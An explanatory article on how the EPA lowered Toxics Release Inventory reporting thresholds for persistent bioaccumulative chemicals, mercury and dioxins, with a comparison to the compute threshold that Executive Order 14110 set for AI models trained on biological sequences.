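# Lowered Toxics Release Inventory thresholds for persistent bioaccumulative chemicals and lead, and the lower compute threshold for biological AI models

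## How reporting thresholds work for toxic chemicals and for AI training

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database of yearly reports from factories, mines, power stations and other facilities on the toxic chemicals they release or manage as waste. A facility must report on a chemical only if the amount it handles in a year exceeds a reporting threshold. For most listed chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds manufactured or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in some other way. Between 1999 and 2001, EPA set far lower thresholds for a small group of chemicals that last a long time in the environment and build up in living things. These thresholds are 100 pounds, 10 pounds or, for dioxins, 0.1 gram (about 0.00022 pounds).

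A US reporting rule for artificial intelligence worked similarly. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, companies had to notify the government about any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data (DNA, RNA or protein sequences), the threshold was 10^23. In both schemes, crossing the threshold creates a duty to report information but does not ban anything.

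| What the lower threshold covers | General threshold | Lower threshold | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most persistent, bioaccumulative chemicals | 25,000 or 10,000 pounds | 100 pounds | 250 or 100 times |
| The most persistent and bioaccumulative ones | 25,000 or 10,000 pounds | 10 pounds | 2,500 or 1,000 times |
| Dioxins | 25,000 or 10,000 pounds | 0.1 gram | about 113 million or 45 million times |
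| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^26 operations | 10^23 operations | 1,000 times |

The threshold reduction for biological models falls within the range of the reductions for chemicals, but the similarity is only numerical without knowing what a pound of a chemical and a computing operation are each a proxy for.

### The inventory before 1999

Congress created the TRI in Section 313 of the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. According to that section, *Toxic chemical release forms* in the U.S. Code, the reports are meant to inform governments and the public, including people who live near the facilities, and to help researchers and people who write future regulations. The section also requires EPA to keep the reports in a computer database that anyone can consult.

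A facility had to report if it had 10 or more full-time employees, belonged to a listed industry, and manufactured, processed or otherwise used a listed chemical above the threshold. According to EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2026), a facility meets the employee test if its workers, including contractors, work a total of 20,000 hours in a year. A plant whose eleven workers each work 1,500 hours has the equivalent of 8.3 full-time employees, so it does not have to report.

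At first, the listed industries included only manufacturing, and the chemical list had more than 300 entries plus 20 chemical categories. EPA added 286 chemicals and categories in 1994 and seven industry groups in 1997, including metal mining, coal mining and power stations that burn coal or oil. This history comes from EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999), the rule that introduced the first lower thresholds.

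Congress wrote the default thresholds into the Act and phased one of them in. The threshold for manufacturing and processing was 75,000 pounds for reports due in July 1988, 50,000 pounds for those due in 1989, and 25,000 pounds from 1990 on. The threshold for other uses was 10,000 pounds from the start.

The three activities have particular meanings:

- To *manufacture* a chemical is to produce or import it, and this includes making it by accident. A power station that burns coal "manufactures" metal compounds in its furnace, although nobody there wants them.
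- To *process* a chemical is to prepare it for sale, usually by putting it into a product, as a paint maker does with the solvent toluene.
- *Otherwise use* covers nearly everything else, such as cleaning machinery with toluene.

A facility totals each activity separately and compares each total with that activity's threshold. If it processes 20,000 pounds of a chemical and otherwise uses 6,000 pounds, it has handled 26,000 pounds but does not have to report, because neither total exceeds its threshold. If it processes 22,000 pounds and otherwise uses 16,000, the second total exceeds its 10,000-pound threshold, so the facility must report its releases and waste from both activities.

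The Act also let EPA change the thresholds for single chemicals, classes of chemicals or categories of facilities. The only condition in the U.S. Code is that a revised threshold "shall obtain reporting on a substantial majority of total releases of the chemical". EPA took this to mean that the database must still include most of the releases facilities already report. On that reading, the condition restrains EPA only when it raises a threshold, because lowering one does not remove any reports. Congress gave no formula for how far EPA could lower a threshold. Before 1999, EPA had never lowered one for any chemical.

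### Throughput triggers the report, and releases go into it

Thresholds apply to throughput, the amount of a chemical that a facility manufactures, processes or otherwise uses during the year. The public later reads mostly about releases and waste, and those amounts can differ greatly from throughput.

A hypothetical plant makes metal fittings and cleans them with a solvent on the TRI list. It has forty full-time workers, so it passes the employee test, and metal fittings fall within the listed industries. The solvent does not end up in the product, so the activity is "otherwise use" and the threshold is 10,000 pounds. The plant uses 9,000 pounds over the year, so it files nothing. The neighbours will not learn from the TRI that 800 pounds of the solvent evaporated through the roof vents, because the threshold depends only on how much the plant uses.

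A paint maker of similar size mixes 30,000 pounds of the same solvent into its paint in a year and loses 5 pounds. It must report because it processed more than 25,000 pounds.

There is a practical case for basing the threshold on throughput, even though it keeps the plant with 160 times the releases out of the database. A facility can usually work out its throughput from purchase records and inventories, whereas releases often have to be estimated. The Act does not require new measurements, and facilities may use data they already hold or make a reasonable estimate. If the threshold were based on releases, a plant would have to estimate its releases to find out whether it had to report them.

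Throughput leaves out any amount of a chemical that sits in storage or equipment all year. In one EPA example, a facility has 100,000 pounds stockpiled from earlier years and feeds 20,000 pounds of it into a process, and only the 20,000 pounds count. In another, a refrigeration unit holds 15,000 pounds of ammonia and the operator adds 2,000. Only the 2,000 pounds count as used, unless the operator replaces the whole charge.

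For compounds of lead or mercury, a facility counts the full weight of the compound toward the threshold but reports only the weight of the metal in what it releases, so the two weights are not directly comparable.

### Form R, Form A and the de minimis exemption

A facility files the full report, Form R, for each chemical by July 1, covering the previous calendar year. It reports the largest amount of the chemical on site at any time, the amounts that went into air, water and land, the amounts it sent elsewhere as waste, and how it treated its waste and how well the treatment worked. The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 also requires it to report on recycling and on steps to produce less waste.

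Form A is a short certification that EPA introduced in 1994 for facilities with little waste. A facility may use it for a chemical if its releases and other production-related waste total no more than 500 pounds and no single activity involves more than 1 million pounds of it. The paint maker with its 5-pound loss would very likely qualify. Form A names the facility and the chemical but gives no quantities, so a reader of the database can infer only that the waste was between zero and 500 pounds.

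EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2015) estimates that reporting one chemical takes an average of about 36 hours on Form R and 22 hours on Form A, the short form. Form A saves less than 40% of the time, even though it leaves out nearly all of the content. Presumably much of the work is the calculation a facility must do to find out which form it may use.

The de minimis exemption applies earlier, when a facility is still adding up its throughput. The facility may ignore a listed chemical in a mixture if its concentration is below 1%, or below 0.1% if the chemical is a carcinogen. EPA created the exemption in 1988 because facilities new to the program would know little about trace ingredients, the traces would add little to the totals, and federal workplace safety rules already used the same cut-offs.

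The second reason weakens as volumes grow. Suppose a plant processes 5 million pounds of a mixture that contains 0.8% of a listed chemical. The mixture contains 40,000 pounds of the chemical, well over the 25,000-pound threshold, but the plant does not have to count any of it. If the chemical were a carcinogen, the plant would have to count all of it.

The de minimis exemption covers impurities that stay in a product but not by-products that a plant separates out or makes in its waste. If a process raises the chemical's concentration above the cut-off, the facility must count it from that point on, even if the concentration later falls. EPA eventually withdrew both Form A and the exemption for persistent, bioaccumulative chemicals, reasoning that small amounts of them matter.

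### Why small releases of a persistent chemical build up

EPA defines a chemical's persistence as the length of time it can exist in the environment before natural processes destroy it. Persistence is usually measured by half-life, the time it takes for half of a given amount to break down. Half-lives differ between water, soil, sediment and air, so the same chemical can persist in a lake bed but break down quickly in the atmosphere.

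A simple calculation shows what this does to a yearly release. Suppose a facility releases the same amount R into a lake bed once a year, and nothing carries the chemical away except decay. If the half-life is h years, the share that survives from one year to the next is f = 2^(−1/h). Just after the nth release, the amount present is

R × (1 + f + f² + … + f^(n−1)) = R × (1 − f^n) / (1 − f).

Over time this levels off at R / (1 − f), where a year's decay equals a year's release. The results for a release of 10 pounds a year are as follows.

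| Half-life | Share left after one year | Present after 10 releases | Eventual ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6% | 10.2 pounds | 10.2 pounds |
| 1 year | 50% | 20 pounds | 20 pounds |
| 10 years | 93.3% | 75 pounds | 149 pounds |

A chemical with a half-life of ten years builds up in the lake bed to about fifteen times the yearly release. If the facility then closed, half of that amount would still be there a decade later.

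If the plant that used 9,000 pounds and lost 800 did so every year with a chemical that has a ten-year half-life, and all the lost chemical settled nearby, the amount in the surroundings would climb toward 12,000 pounds. That is more than the reporting threshold, but the plant would never have had to file a report.

The first row of the table uses a half-life of two months, the shortest in water, soil or sediment at which EPA would call a chemical persistent. At that half-life, there is almost no build-up from one year to the next. The accumulation argument is therefore strong for chemicals that last for years but weak, at least on this simple model, for those near EPA's cutoff, where the case for a lower threshold depends more on what happens inside living things.

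Bioaccumulation is the buildup of a chemical in an organism to a higher concentration than in its surroundings. The bioaccumulation factor is the ratio of the two concentrations. If lake water contains 1 part per billion of a chemical and the fish contain 1,000 parts per billion, the factor is 1,000. EPA chose this value as its criterion. A related figure, the bioconcentration factor, counts only what the animal absorbs from the water, not what it takes in with food and sediment. Most of the data come from fish and other aquatic life.

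The effects of the two properties multiply. If the concentration in the water rises fifteenfold because the chemical does not break down, and the ratio between fish and water stays constant, the concentration in the fish also rises fifteenfold, from a level that was already a thousand times that of the water. The default thresholds do not account for either effect, so ten thousand pounds of a solvent that lasts for days triggers the same form as ten thousand pounds of a chemical that lasts for decades.

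### Training compute

For AI models, training compute corresponds to throughput. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training the model. That total depends on how many operations each chip performs per second, how many chips run, and for how long.

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, by running it over a large body of data. The data come in small units called tokens: pieces of words for a language model, often single amino acids for a protein model. The common estimate is

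training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. Data used twice in training count twice. In designs that use only some of the parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

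A protein model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^23 operations to train. It would have exceeded the 2023 order's threshold for biological models but fallen short of the general threshold by a factor of about 800. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

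Hardware performance also gives an idea of who could be near each threshold. The NVIDIA H100, a standard AI chip when the order came out, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, 10^23 operations take about 69,000 chip-hours, or a hundred chips running for a month. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, assumes a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which he calls optimistic. At that price, the computing costs roughly $125,000, compared with $125 million for 10^26 operations. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they suggest that a university laboratory might reach the lower threshold.

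Regulators like compute as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, so precautions can apply to the training itself. Outsiders can also check it, because a cloud company knows how much computing it has rented out without seeing the model or the data. More compute also tends to produce more capable models. Heim concedes, though, that the link to risk is probably the most controversial part of the case, and he wants the threshold to be only a first filter that leads to closer evaluation.

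There is no standard method for deciding what to include in the total. Heim would count only the main training run and leave out fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, because customers may fine-tune the same model many times and each version would otherwise need its own report. This leaves later work uncounted, and by his account, improvements made after the main run can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. He would therefore set the threshold with a margin for these improvements.

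## Exemptions removed, costs forecast and reports received

The de minimis exemption let facilities ignore chemicals present at very low concentrations, as mercury is in steel. In an example EPA gave in the 1999 rule, a plant that remelts steel processes and releases more than 100 pounds of mercury in a year. With the exemption in place, the plant would not have had to report any of it, even after the mercury threshold was lowered to 10 pounds.

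Other rules would have hidden small quantities even at facilities that did report. Form A would have left out quantities altogether. On the full Form R, a facility could report a release below 1,000 pounds as a range, and round half a pound or less down to zero. These rules made some sense when thresholds were in the tens of thousands of pounds. But EPA expected most releases of persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) chemicals to be small enough for range reporting, so it changed all four rules for these chemicals, starting with the year 2000.

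| | Most TRI chemicals | PBT chemicals from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces in mixtures | Facility may ignore them below 1% or 0.1% | Facility counts them at any concentration it knows of |
| Short form | Form A allowed with up to 500 pounds of waste | Form R only |
| Releases below 1,000 pounds | A range or a number | A number |
| Very small releases | Whole pounds; 0.5 pound or less may become zero | Everything above 0.1 pound, as precisely as the data allow |

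### What the de minimis exemption covered

The exemption applied to four activities: importing a chemical in a mixture, processing it, otherwise using it, and manufacturing it as an impurity. It never covered by-products, such as those that form when a facility burns fuel or treats its wastewater.

Several commenters argued that removing the exemption would add little because many PBT chemicals are by-products, which facilities already had to count. EPA agreed that many are by-products but cited the example of steel production, where the mercury arrives in the raw material.

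EPA also argued that none of its 1988 reasons for the exemption held for PBT chemicals. Facilities could now look up trace concentrations in EPA's industry guides, trade association handbooks and the US Geological Survey's coal quality database, which dated from the mid-1970s but had only recently gone online. Traces could easily add up to 10 pounds. The workplace safety regulators who chose 1% in 1983 had considered people who handle a mixture at work, but not whether a chemical persists or builds up in animals.

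Companies replied that they would have to search the safety data sheet of every product on site for traces, and that the sheets need not list ingredients below the old cut-offs anyway. EPA answered that a facility does not have to count a chemical if it has no information about the concentration and no basis for a reasonable estimate. This removes much of the burden, but it makes a facility's reports depend on what it knows. That knowledge comes partly from suppliers, who must notify customers of listed chemicals in their products. EPA kept the de minimis exemption for those notices because it thought customers already had enough information. A customer who relies on the supplier may therefore never learn of a 0.5% trace, and would then not count it.

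Some commenters wanted to lower the exemption's concentration cut-off in proportion to the reporting thresholds, from 1% at 10,000 pounds to 0.01% at 100 pounds and 0.001% at 10 pounds. EPA saw no reason to scale down a figure that came from worker safety. Under the proposal, a facility that handled 100 million pounds of material just below the 0.001% cut-off could have had almost 1,000 pounds of the chemical without having to report, despite the 10-pound threshold.

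Others asked EPA to limit PBT reporting to facilities that manufacture the chemicals, where they thought reductions would be easiest. EPA refused because processing and use can also release a chemical for the first time, and because users can reduce releases too, for instance by avoiding contaminated materials.

### How much coal contains 10 pounds of mercury

One commenter argued that coal contains too little mercury to pose an apparent risk to the public. EPA replied that people's exposure depends on how much mercury reaches an ecosystem and by what route, and much less on its concentration in the coal.

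The amount of coal that contains 10 pounds of mercury is 10 pounds divided by the concentration. At 0.1 part per million by weight, a round figure for illustration, this is

10 pounds ÷ 0.0000001 = 100 million pounds of coal, or 50,000 short tons.

| Mercury in the coal | Coal containing 10 pounds | Coal containing 10,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 part per million | 100,000 tons | 100 million tons |
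| 0.1 part per million | 50,000 tons | 50 million tons |
| 0.2 part per million | 25,000 tons | 25 million tons |

If a ton of coal generates about 2,000 kilowatt-hours, 50,000 tons would run an 11-megawatt power station for a year. Reaching the old 10,000-pound threshold would take a station of about 11,400 megawatts, far larger than any coal-fired station in the United States. On these assumptions, lowering the threshold extended coverage from no coal-fired power stations to nearly all of them. The tonnage also depends on the mercury's chemical form, because a facility counts the full weight of a compound. If all the mercury became mercury chloride, about 37,000 tons of coal would reach the new threshold.

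Power stations were affected mainly by the lower threshold, rather than by the removal of the de minimis exemption. Burning coal turns the mercury compounds in it into mercury chloride or elemental mercury, and the exemption never covered by-products like these. The removal matters more for a company that washes and prepares coal for sale, because it processes the mercury in the coal without making any. At 0.1 part per million, the mercury concentration is 1/100,000 of the exemption's 1% cut-off, so before 2000 the company could have ignored the mercury in any amount of coal.

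Many power stations had good data for their first reports. During 1999, EPA used the Clean Air Act to make every coal-fired plant above 25 megawatts submit analyses of the mercury in its coal, and a sample of these plants also had to test their smokestack emissions. At the concentration above, a 25-megawatt plant would reach the 10-pound reporting threshold if it ran for a little under half the year.

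### Form A, range codes and tenths of a pound

EPA considered Form A "virtually useless" to a community assessing its risk from PBT chemicals. The form leaves an uncertainty of up to 500 pounds, which is fifty times the mercury threshold.

One commenter suggested keeping a short form with a lower limit, somewhere between 10 and 100 pounds. The commenter cited a study for the Small Business Administration of petroleum depots, expected to be the largest group of new reporters, and said that most of the full reports avoided would have shown zero releases. EPA answered that even small quantities matter and that it wanted several years of data before considering a new limit, which does not really address the reports of zero releases. It gave a better answer to another commenter, saying that a facility with no releases may still send the chemical through the neighbourhood as waste, and that Form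 R shows how much and where it goes. When a proposal to exempt the depots' processing of petroleum products came up during review by other agencies, EPA put off the decision and asked for evidence that the depots handled very small amounts.

The range codes stood for 1 to 10, 11 to 499 and 500 to 999 pounds. EPA objected that a reader could take a release of 501 pounds, reported as 500 to 999, to be 999 pounds, an error of nearly 100%. Industry objected that estimating an exact number would be a heavy burden. EPA checked this against the 1997 reports and found that when an amount was small enough for a range code, facilities had given a number 64% of the time (66,842 cases, compared with 37,168 in which they used a code).

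This is reasonable evidence that most facilities can produce a specific number without much trouble, but weaker evidence about the remaining 36%, which may have used ranges because they had nothing better. The amounts do not explain the choice, since the average was about 204 pounds in both groups if each range is counted at its midpoint, as EPA did.

Commenters also feared that exact numbers would expose trade secrets. EPA pointed out that the law allows trade secret claims only for a chemical's identity. Facilities could also still report the largest amount on site during the year as a range, the only figure for which Congress had discussed ranges.

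Without the change to rounding, many facilities with small releases would have reported zero. A plant that handles 10 pounds of mercury and loses 4% of it releases 0.4 pound. A hundred such plants release 40 pounds, and under the old rule all of it could have been missing from the database. EPA first proposed that facilities report amounts of PBT chemicals above 0.1 pound to two significant digits, and amounts of 10 pounds or more in whole numbers. After receiving comments on the limits of the data, EPA told facilities to report as precisely as their data and methods support.

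### Estimates without new measurements

Whenever companies predicted large testing bills, EPA replied that Section 313 requires only existing data or reasonable estimates. Mining companies, for example, said that the rock they move varies too much for them to know its trace content without constant testing. EPA answered that they did not have to test, and that many of them could make a reasonable estimate from what they already knew.

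Estimates become unreliable at low quantities, especially when they depend on subtracting one large number from another. Suppose a plant buys 1,000 pounds of a chemical and calculates that 995 pounds left the plant in its products, so it reports a loss of 5 pounds. If each of the two larger figures could be wrong by 1%, the true loss could be anything from zero to about 25 pounds. Commenters raised this problem and said that single numbers would give a false impression of precision.

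They had a point, although the old ranges did not express uncertainty either. A plant that carefully measured 12 pounds and one that roughly guessed 400 would both have reported 11 to 499 pounds. EPA addressed the problem with a code on Form R that shows whether an estimate comes from monitoring, a calculation of inputs and outputs, a published emission factor or engineering judgment. The code does not show the size of the error. EPA's *2000 Toxics Release Inventory Data Release Questions and Answers* (2002) warns users that differences between facilities can result from how they make their estimates.

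Errors also affect which facilities report. A plant that burns 60,000 tons of coal a year exceeds the 10-pound threshold if it assumes the coal contains 0.1 part per million of mercury, but not if it assumes 0.05. Common guidance would make reporting decisions more consistent. But the mercury guidance listed on EPA's *Persistent, Bioaccumulative, and Toxic (PBT) Chemicals Rules* page is dated August 2001, a month after the normal deadline for the first reports. Facilities may have had an earlier version.

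### The 1999 forecast

EPA predicted that the rule would bring in 19,990 additional reports a year from 11,257 facilities, of which 3,114 would be new to the TRI. It expected about 110,000 reports from 27,500 facilities across the whole inventory for 1998, so the rule would have increased that number of reports by about 18%.

The predicted cost to industry was $145 million in the first year and $80 million in each later year, when facilities would know the requirements and could update their previous reports. This comes to about $7,250 per report at first and $4,000 afterwards. EPA expected to spend $2 million in the first year and $1.6 million a year after that.

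EPA had forecast 17,329 reports and costs of $126 million for the proposed rule, published earlier in 1999. Much of the increase came from data EPA received during the comment period on the amount of polycyclic aromatic compounds in fuel oil. These compounds are a family of carcinogens found in coal and oil and also formed when they burn. About 18,000 manufacturers covered by the TRI used fuel oil. The forecast for the compounds rose from 4,699 reports to 7,166, even though EPA had raised the threshold from the proposed 10 pounds to 100. With thresholds this low, a revised figure for one trace ingredient could add thousands of reports to the forecast.

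EPA also considered reducing the burden by applying the lower thresholds only every other year. Most commenters opposed this. Facilities would have had to switch between two sets of rules, and the data would have had a gap every second year.

### Benefits and the cost per pound

EPA put no dollar value on the benefits. It distinguished the value of the information itself, for example to someone choosing where to live, from the benefits that might follow if facilities reduced their releases. Reductions also cost money, so only their benefits minus their costs would count. EPA said the economics of information was not developed enough to value the information, and that it could not predict how facilities would respond.

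Some commenters wanted EPA at least to estimate how many pounds of releases the rule would reveal, and so the reporting cost per pound. EPA gave several reasons for refusing:

- Existing estimates mostly covered whole industries and a single medium, such as air. Nobody knew how the totals divided among facilities, or how releases related to the throughput that triggers a report.
- The ratio would be biased. EPA deliberately made high estimates of the number of reports so as not to understate costs, while estimates of releases missed sources that nobody had yet identified. Both errors make each pound look more expensive.
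- Pounds do not measure the value of information. Learning about a release of 20,000 pounds is not necessarily worth twice as much to a community as learning about 10,000, because toxicity, exposure and other nearby sources matter too.

The last argument is the strongest because it would hold even if the data were perfect. It also meant that the rule could not be tested numerically. EPA offered no other measure of benefit to weigh against the $145 million cost, so its analysis could not have shown whether a 10-pound threshold was better value than a 50-pound one.

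### The reports for 2000

EPA received far fewer reports than it had forecast. EPA's *2000 Toxics Release Inventory Data for PBT Chemicals* (2018) gives the number of forms for each chemical. The table leaves out dioxins, for which the forecast was much closer.

| Chemical | Forecast of additional reports | All reports filed for 2000 | Filed as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polycyclic aromatic compounds (category) | 7,166 | 2,184 | 30% |
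| Mercury and its compounds | 5,346 | 1,596 | 30% |
| Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) | 2,310 | 171 | 7% |
| Benzo(g,h,i)perylene | 909 | 1,366 | 150% |
| Hexachlorobenzene | 778 | 100 | 13% |
| Pentachlorobenzene | 707 | 20 | 3% |
| Eight pesticides | 264 | 138 | 52% |
| Octachlorostyrene | 230 | 4 | 2% |
| Tetrabromobisphenol A | 150 | 48 | 32% |
| Total | 17,860 | 5,627 | 32% |

This comparison makes the forecast look slightly more accurate than it was, because the forecast covered only additional reports, while the reports filed include any that facilities would have sent under the old thresholds.

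EPA also counted the additional forms directly and found 6,947 from 3,543 facilities. Of these facilities, 762 had reported no chemicals for 1999, whereas EPA had forecast 3,114 such newcomers. The 6,947 forms exceed the 6,901 that EPA lists for all PBT chemicals including dioxins, presumably because they include vanadium compounds, which the same rule added to the inventory at the ordinary thresholds. If EPA's average cost per report was right, the first year cost industry about $50 million instead of $145 million. This estimate excludes the time spent by facilities that did the calculations and found they did not have to report.

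EPA's deliberately high estimates may account for part of the shortfall. Another likely cause is the rule that a facility need not count what it has no information about. An analyst can assume that a type of process makes octachlorostyrene, but a plant with neither test results nor a published emission factor may have no basis for an estimate. Commenters described octachlorostyrene and hexachlorobenzene as unintended by-products, and both fell far short of the forecast. Some facilities may also have failed to file required reports. The totals do not show how much each factor contributed, and none of these factors explains why benzo(g,h,i)perylene, one of the polycyclic compounds, exceeded its forecast by half.

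The reports also show how much cost per pound would have varied between chemicals. Facilities filed six forms for the pesticide isodrin and reported releases of 3 pounds in total. At $7,250 a form, that is about $14,500 a pound, compared with less than $3 for mercury. The difference comes from the quantities reported, not from how harmful either chemical is, which supports EPA's decision not to use the ratio.

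EPA recorded 4.3 million pounds of releases of mercury and its compounds for 2000, based on the weights facilities reported. About 3.2 million pounds went onto or into land at the facilities, outside hazardous-waste landfills. About 164,000 pounds went into the air and 2,300 into water. Releases of the polycyclic compounds, including benzo(g,h,i)perylene, came to 5.4 million pounds. Of this, 1.9 million pounds went into the air, almost nine-tenths of all the PBT chemicals that facilities reported releasing to air.

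Facilities reported releasing 1.46 million pounds of PCBs in 2000. The TRI counts landfill disposal as a release, and 94% of the total went into hazardous-waste landfills at the reporting facilities. About 5,900 pounds reached air or water. Before the rule, power companies had worried that readers would mistake the destruction of old PCB transformers for pollution, and that this would discourage companies from removing them. EPA replied that Form R lists waste treatment separately from releases. In 2000, facilities treated 11.9 million pounds of PCBs on site, about eight times as much as they released.

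A commenter had warned that lower thresholds would make releases appear to rise when only the reporting had changed. To avoid this, EPA left PBT chemicals out of its comparison of releases from 1995 to 2000. The earliest baseline for these chemicals under the new rules is therefore 2000. Any estimate of how much public reporting reduced their releases has to start from that year and separate the effect of reporting from the effects of emission limits and other regulations.

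## Dioxins: 0.1 gram

Dioxins are chlorinated compounds that industry has almost no reason to make. They form by accident when materials containing carbon and chlorine burn, and in some chemical processes that use chlorine. The amounts are tiny, so a threshold of 10 pounds, the lowest EPA set for any other chemical, would have produced almost no reports. EPA therefore chose 0.1 gram a year, about a tenth of the weight of a paper clip.

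The dioxin threshold is about 45,000 times lower than the next lowest threshold, which is 10 pounds (4,536 grams). It is about 113 million times lower than the general threshold of 25,000 pounds (11.3 million grams).

### The 17 compounds and how they form

In a dioxin molecule, two oxygen atoms join two benzene rings, which are six-sided rings of carbon. Furans, which EPA counts as "dioxin-like", have one oxygen atom and a direct bond between the rings. Chlorine can attach to either kind of molecule at up to eight numbered positions. The TRI category contains the 7 dioxins and 10 furans that have chlorine at positions 2, 3, 7 and 8, whether or not they have more elsewhere. Toxicologists compare the toxicity of the others with that of TCDD, the dioxin with chlorine at only those four positions.

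The 17 compounds act on the body in similar ways but differ greatly in strength. Toxicologists therefore give each one a weight relative to TCDD, which has a weight of 1. Multiplying the mass of each compound by its weight and adding the results gives the toxic equivalents (TEQ) of a mixture:

TEQ = (mass 1 × weight 1) + (mass 2 × weight 2) + … + (mass 17 × weight 17).

A mixture of 1 gram of TCDD and 50 grams of a compound with a toxicity weight of 0.001 has a mass of 51 grams but a TEQ of only 1.05 grams.

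EPA gives soil half-lives of more than 20 years for all the compounds except TCDD, whose range is 1.5 to 20 years. With a 20-year half-life and no loss except decay, releases of 0.1 gram a year would build up to nearly 3 grams, about 29 times the yearly amount.

Bioaccumulation is a weaker reason for the low dioxin threshold than EPA made it sound. EPA's 10-pound tier was for chemicals with a half-life of at least six months and a bioaccumulation factor of at least 5,000. Only 6 of the 17 compounds in the dioxin category exceed 5,000 in EPA's own data, although EPA wrote that most had values close to or well above it. Of the 21 polycyclic aromatic compounds, 16 exceed it, yet EPA gave that category a threshold of 100 pounds. Dioxins stood apart because a facility makes so little of them and because there was evidence of harm at parts per trillion.

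Coal contains hydrocarbons and chlorine, the ingredients for dioxins. One commenter argued that a power company cannot reasonably remove either before burning the coal, so some dioxin may be unavoidable. EPA accepted this but pointed out that dioxins do not always form when the ingredients are present. Operators can sometimes reduce or even eliminate dioxins by controlling the composition of the fuel, the temperature and how long the gases spend in each part of the system. Chemical manufacturing can also leave dioxins in a product, and commenters gave the example of pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative.

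Several commenters wanted EPA to leave out the compounds with seven or eight chlorine atoms because they are the least toxic. They pointed to short, high-dose animal studies that found few dioxin-like effects. EPA explained that these compounds hardly dissolve in water, so an animal given a large dose absorbs little of it. In longer studies at low doses, animals absorb more and do show the effects. A World Health Organization panel that had just reviewed the same evidence cut the weights of the two compounds with eight chlorines by a factor of ten but kept them on its list.

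On PCBs, critics wanted a wider category. Eleven PCBs have flat molecules and can act like dioxins, and EPA had planned in 1997 to include them. EPA's *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals; Proposed Rule* (1999) instead left them with the other PCBs, which got a 10-pound threshold. Critics objected that a facility could make several pounds of PCBs a year, some of them dioxin-like, and never report. One cited an EPA document that put people's dietary intake of dioxins and furans at 1 to 3 picograms TEQ per kilogram of body weight a day, and at 3 to 6 with the PCBs included, which would make the PCBs roughly half of the total.

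EPA answered that it knew of no ready way to estimate the 11 PCBs separately, and that listing them would not require anyone to measure them. That is a fair practical point, but as a result some compounds with dioxin-like effects have a threshold about 45,000 times higher than the one for dioxins.

### From the petition to 0.1 gram

The category began with a petition from Communities for a Better Environment, a California environmental group. The Act lets anyone petition EPA to add a chemical to the list and gives the agency 180 days to propose a rule or explain its refusal. In May 1997, EPA proposed to add dioxins.

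Many commenters on that proposal asked for a threshold of zero. EPA preferred a very low number because it would give facilities "a clear indicator of when they are required to report." A facility with a furnace could hardly ever prove that it had made no dioxin at all, but it can estimate how much it made and compare the estimate with 0.1 gram.

EPA proposed a threshold of 0.1 gram in January 1999 and adopted it in October. Facilities that reach the threshold must report releases and other waste above 0.0001 gram if their data support that precision.

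EPA's reasons support a very low threshold but do not justify choosing 0.1 gram over 0.05 gram or 1 gram. The case against a 10-pound threshold is much clearer. One commenter cited an estimate of 2,973 grams TEQ for all US dioxin emissions in a year, less than the 4,536 grams in 10 pounds. The raw mass of those emissions was larger, because most of the compounds have toxicity weights well below 1 in the TEQ calculation. Even so, a single facility that made 10 pounds would have been exceptional.

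The same commenter used the estimate to argue that 0.1 gram was too low. A facility that made 0.1 gram of a compound with a weight of 0.001 would produce 0.0001 gram TEQ, and it would take about 30 million such facilities to match the national total. EPA replied that a small share of national releases can still matter to people nearby, and that a report of little or no release is also useful to them. EPA's reasoning fits the purpose of the inventory, but it would justify almost any threshold above zero.

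### Why meat and milk narrowed the category

The 0.1-gram threshold was low enough to cover dioxins that industry had released years before. These dioxins settle on soil and plants, and animals that eat them accumulate dioxins in their fat. A company that processes meat or milk therefore processes dioxins too. EPA expected that it might receive thousands of reports, mainly from food processors, unless it limited the reporting requirement.

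If meat contains 10 parts per trillion of the 17 compounds, a round figure for illustration, then 10,000 metric tons of it contains 0.1 gram, the reporting threshold. With a 10-pound threshold, a plant would have to report only after handling about 450 million metric tons in a year.

The reports from food processors would not have revealed any new pollution. EPA wanted to know which facilities were adding dioxins to the environment, so in January 1999 it proposed to limit the category to dioxins that a facility manufactures, whether deliberately or by accident.

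Several commenters welcomed the limit because it spared companies that only handle raw materials. Others pointed out that, under the proposed wording, companies that treat wood with pentachlorophenol would not have had to report. Pentachlorophenol contains dioxins formed during its manufacture, and treating wood with it can release them for the first time. One commenter suggested that if EPA wanted to exempt meat and other animal products, it should do so directly.

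EPA agreed that its wording was too broad and changed it. The final category covers manufacturing, but it covers processing and other uses only where the dioxins are contaminants in a chemical and formed during that chemical's manufacture. The table applies both versions to three hypothetical facilities, each handling 0.3 gram of dioxins a year and meeting the other conditions for reporting.

| Facility | Source of the dioxins | January 1999 proposal | Final rule |
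|---|---|---|---|
| Cement kiln | Form in the kiln | Reports | Reports |
| Wood treatment plant | Contaminate the pentachlorophenol it buys | Does not report | Reports |
| Dairy | Already in the milk | Does not report | Does not report |

EPA did not extend the limit to other PBT chemicals, because none of them had both such a low threshold and so many potential reports of old pollution.

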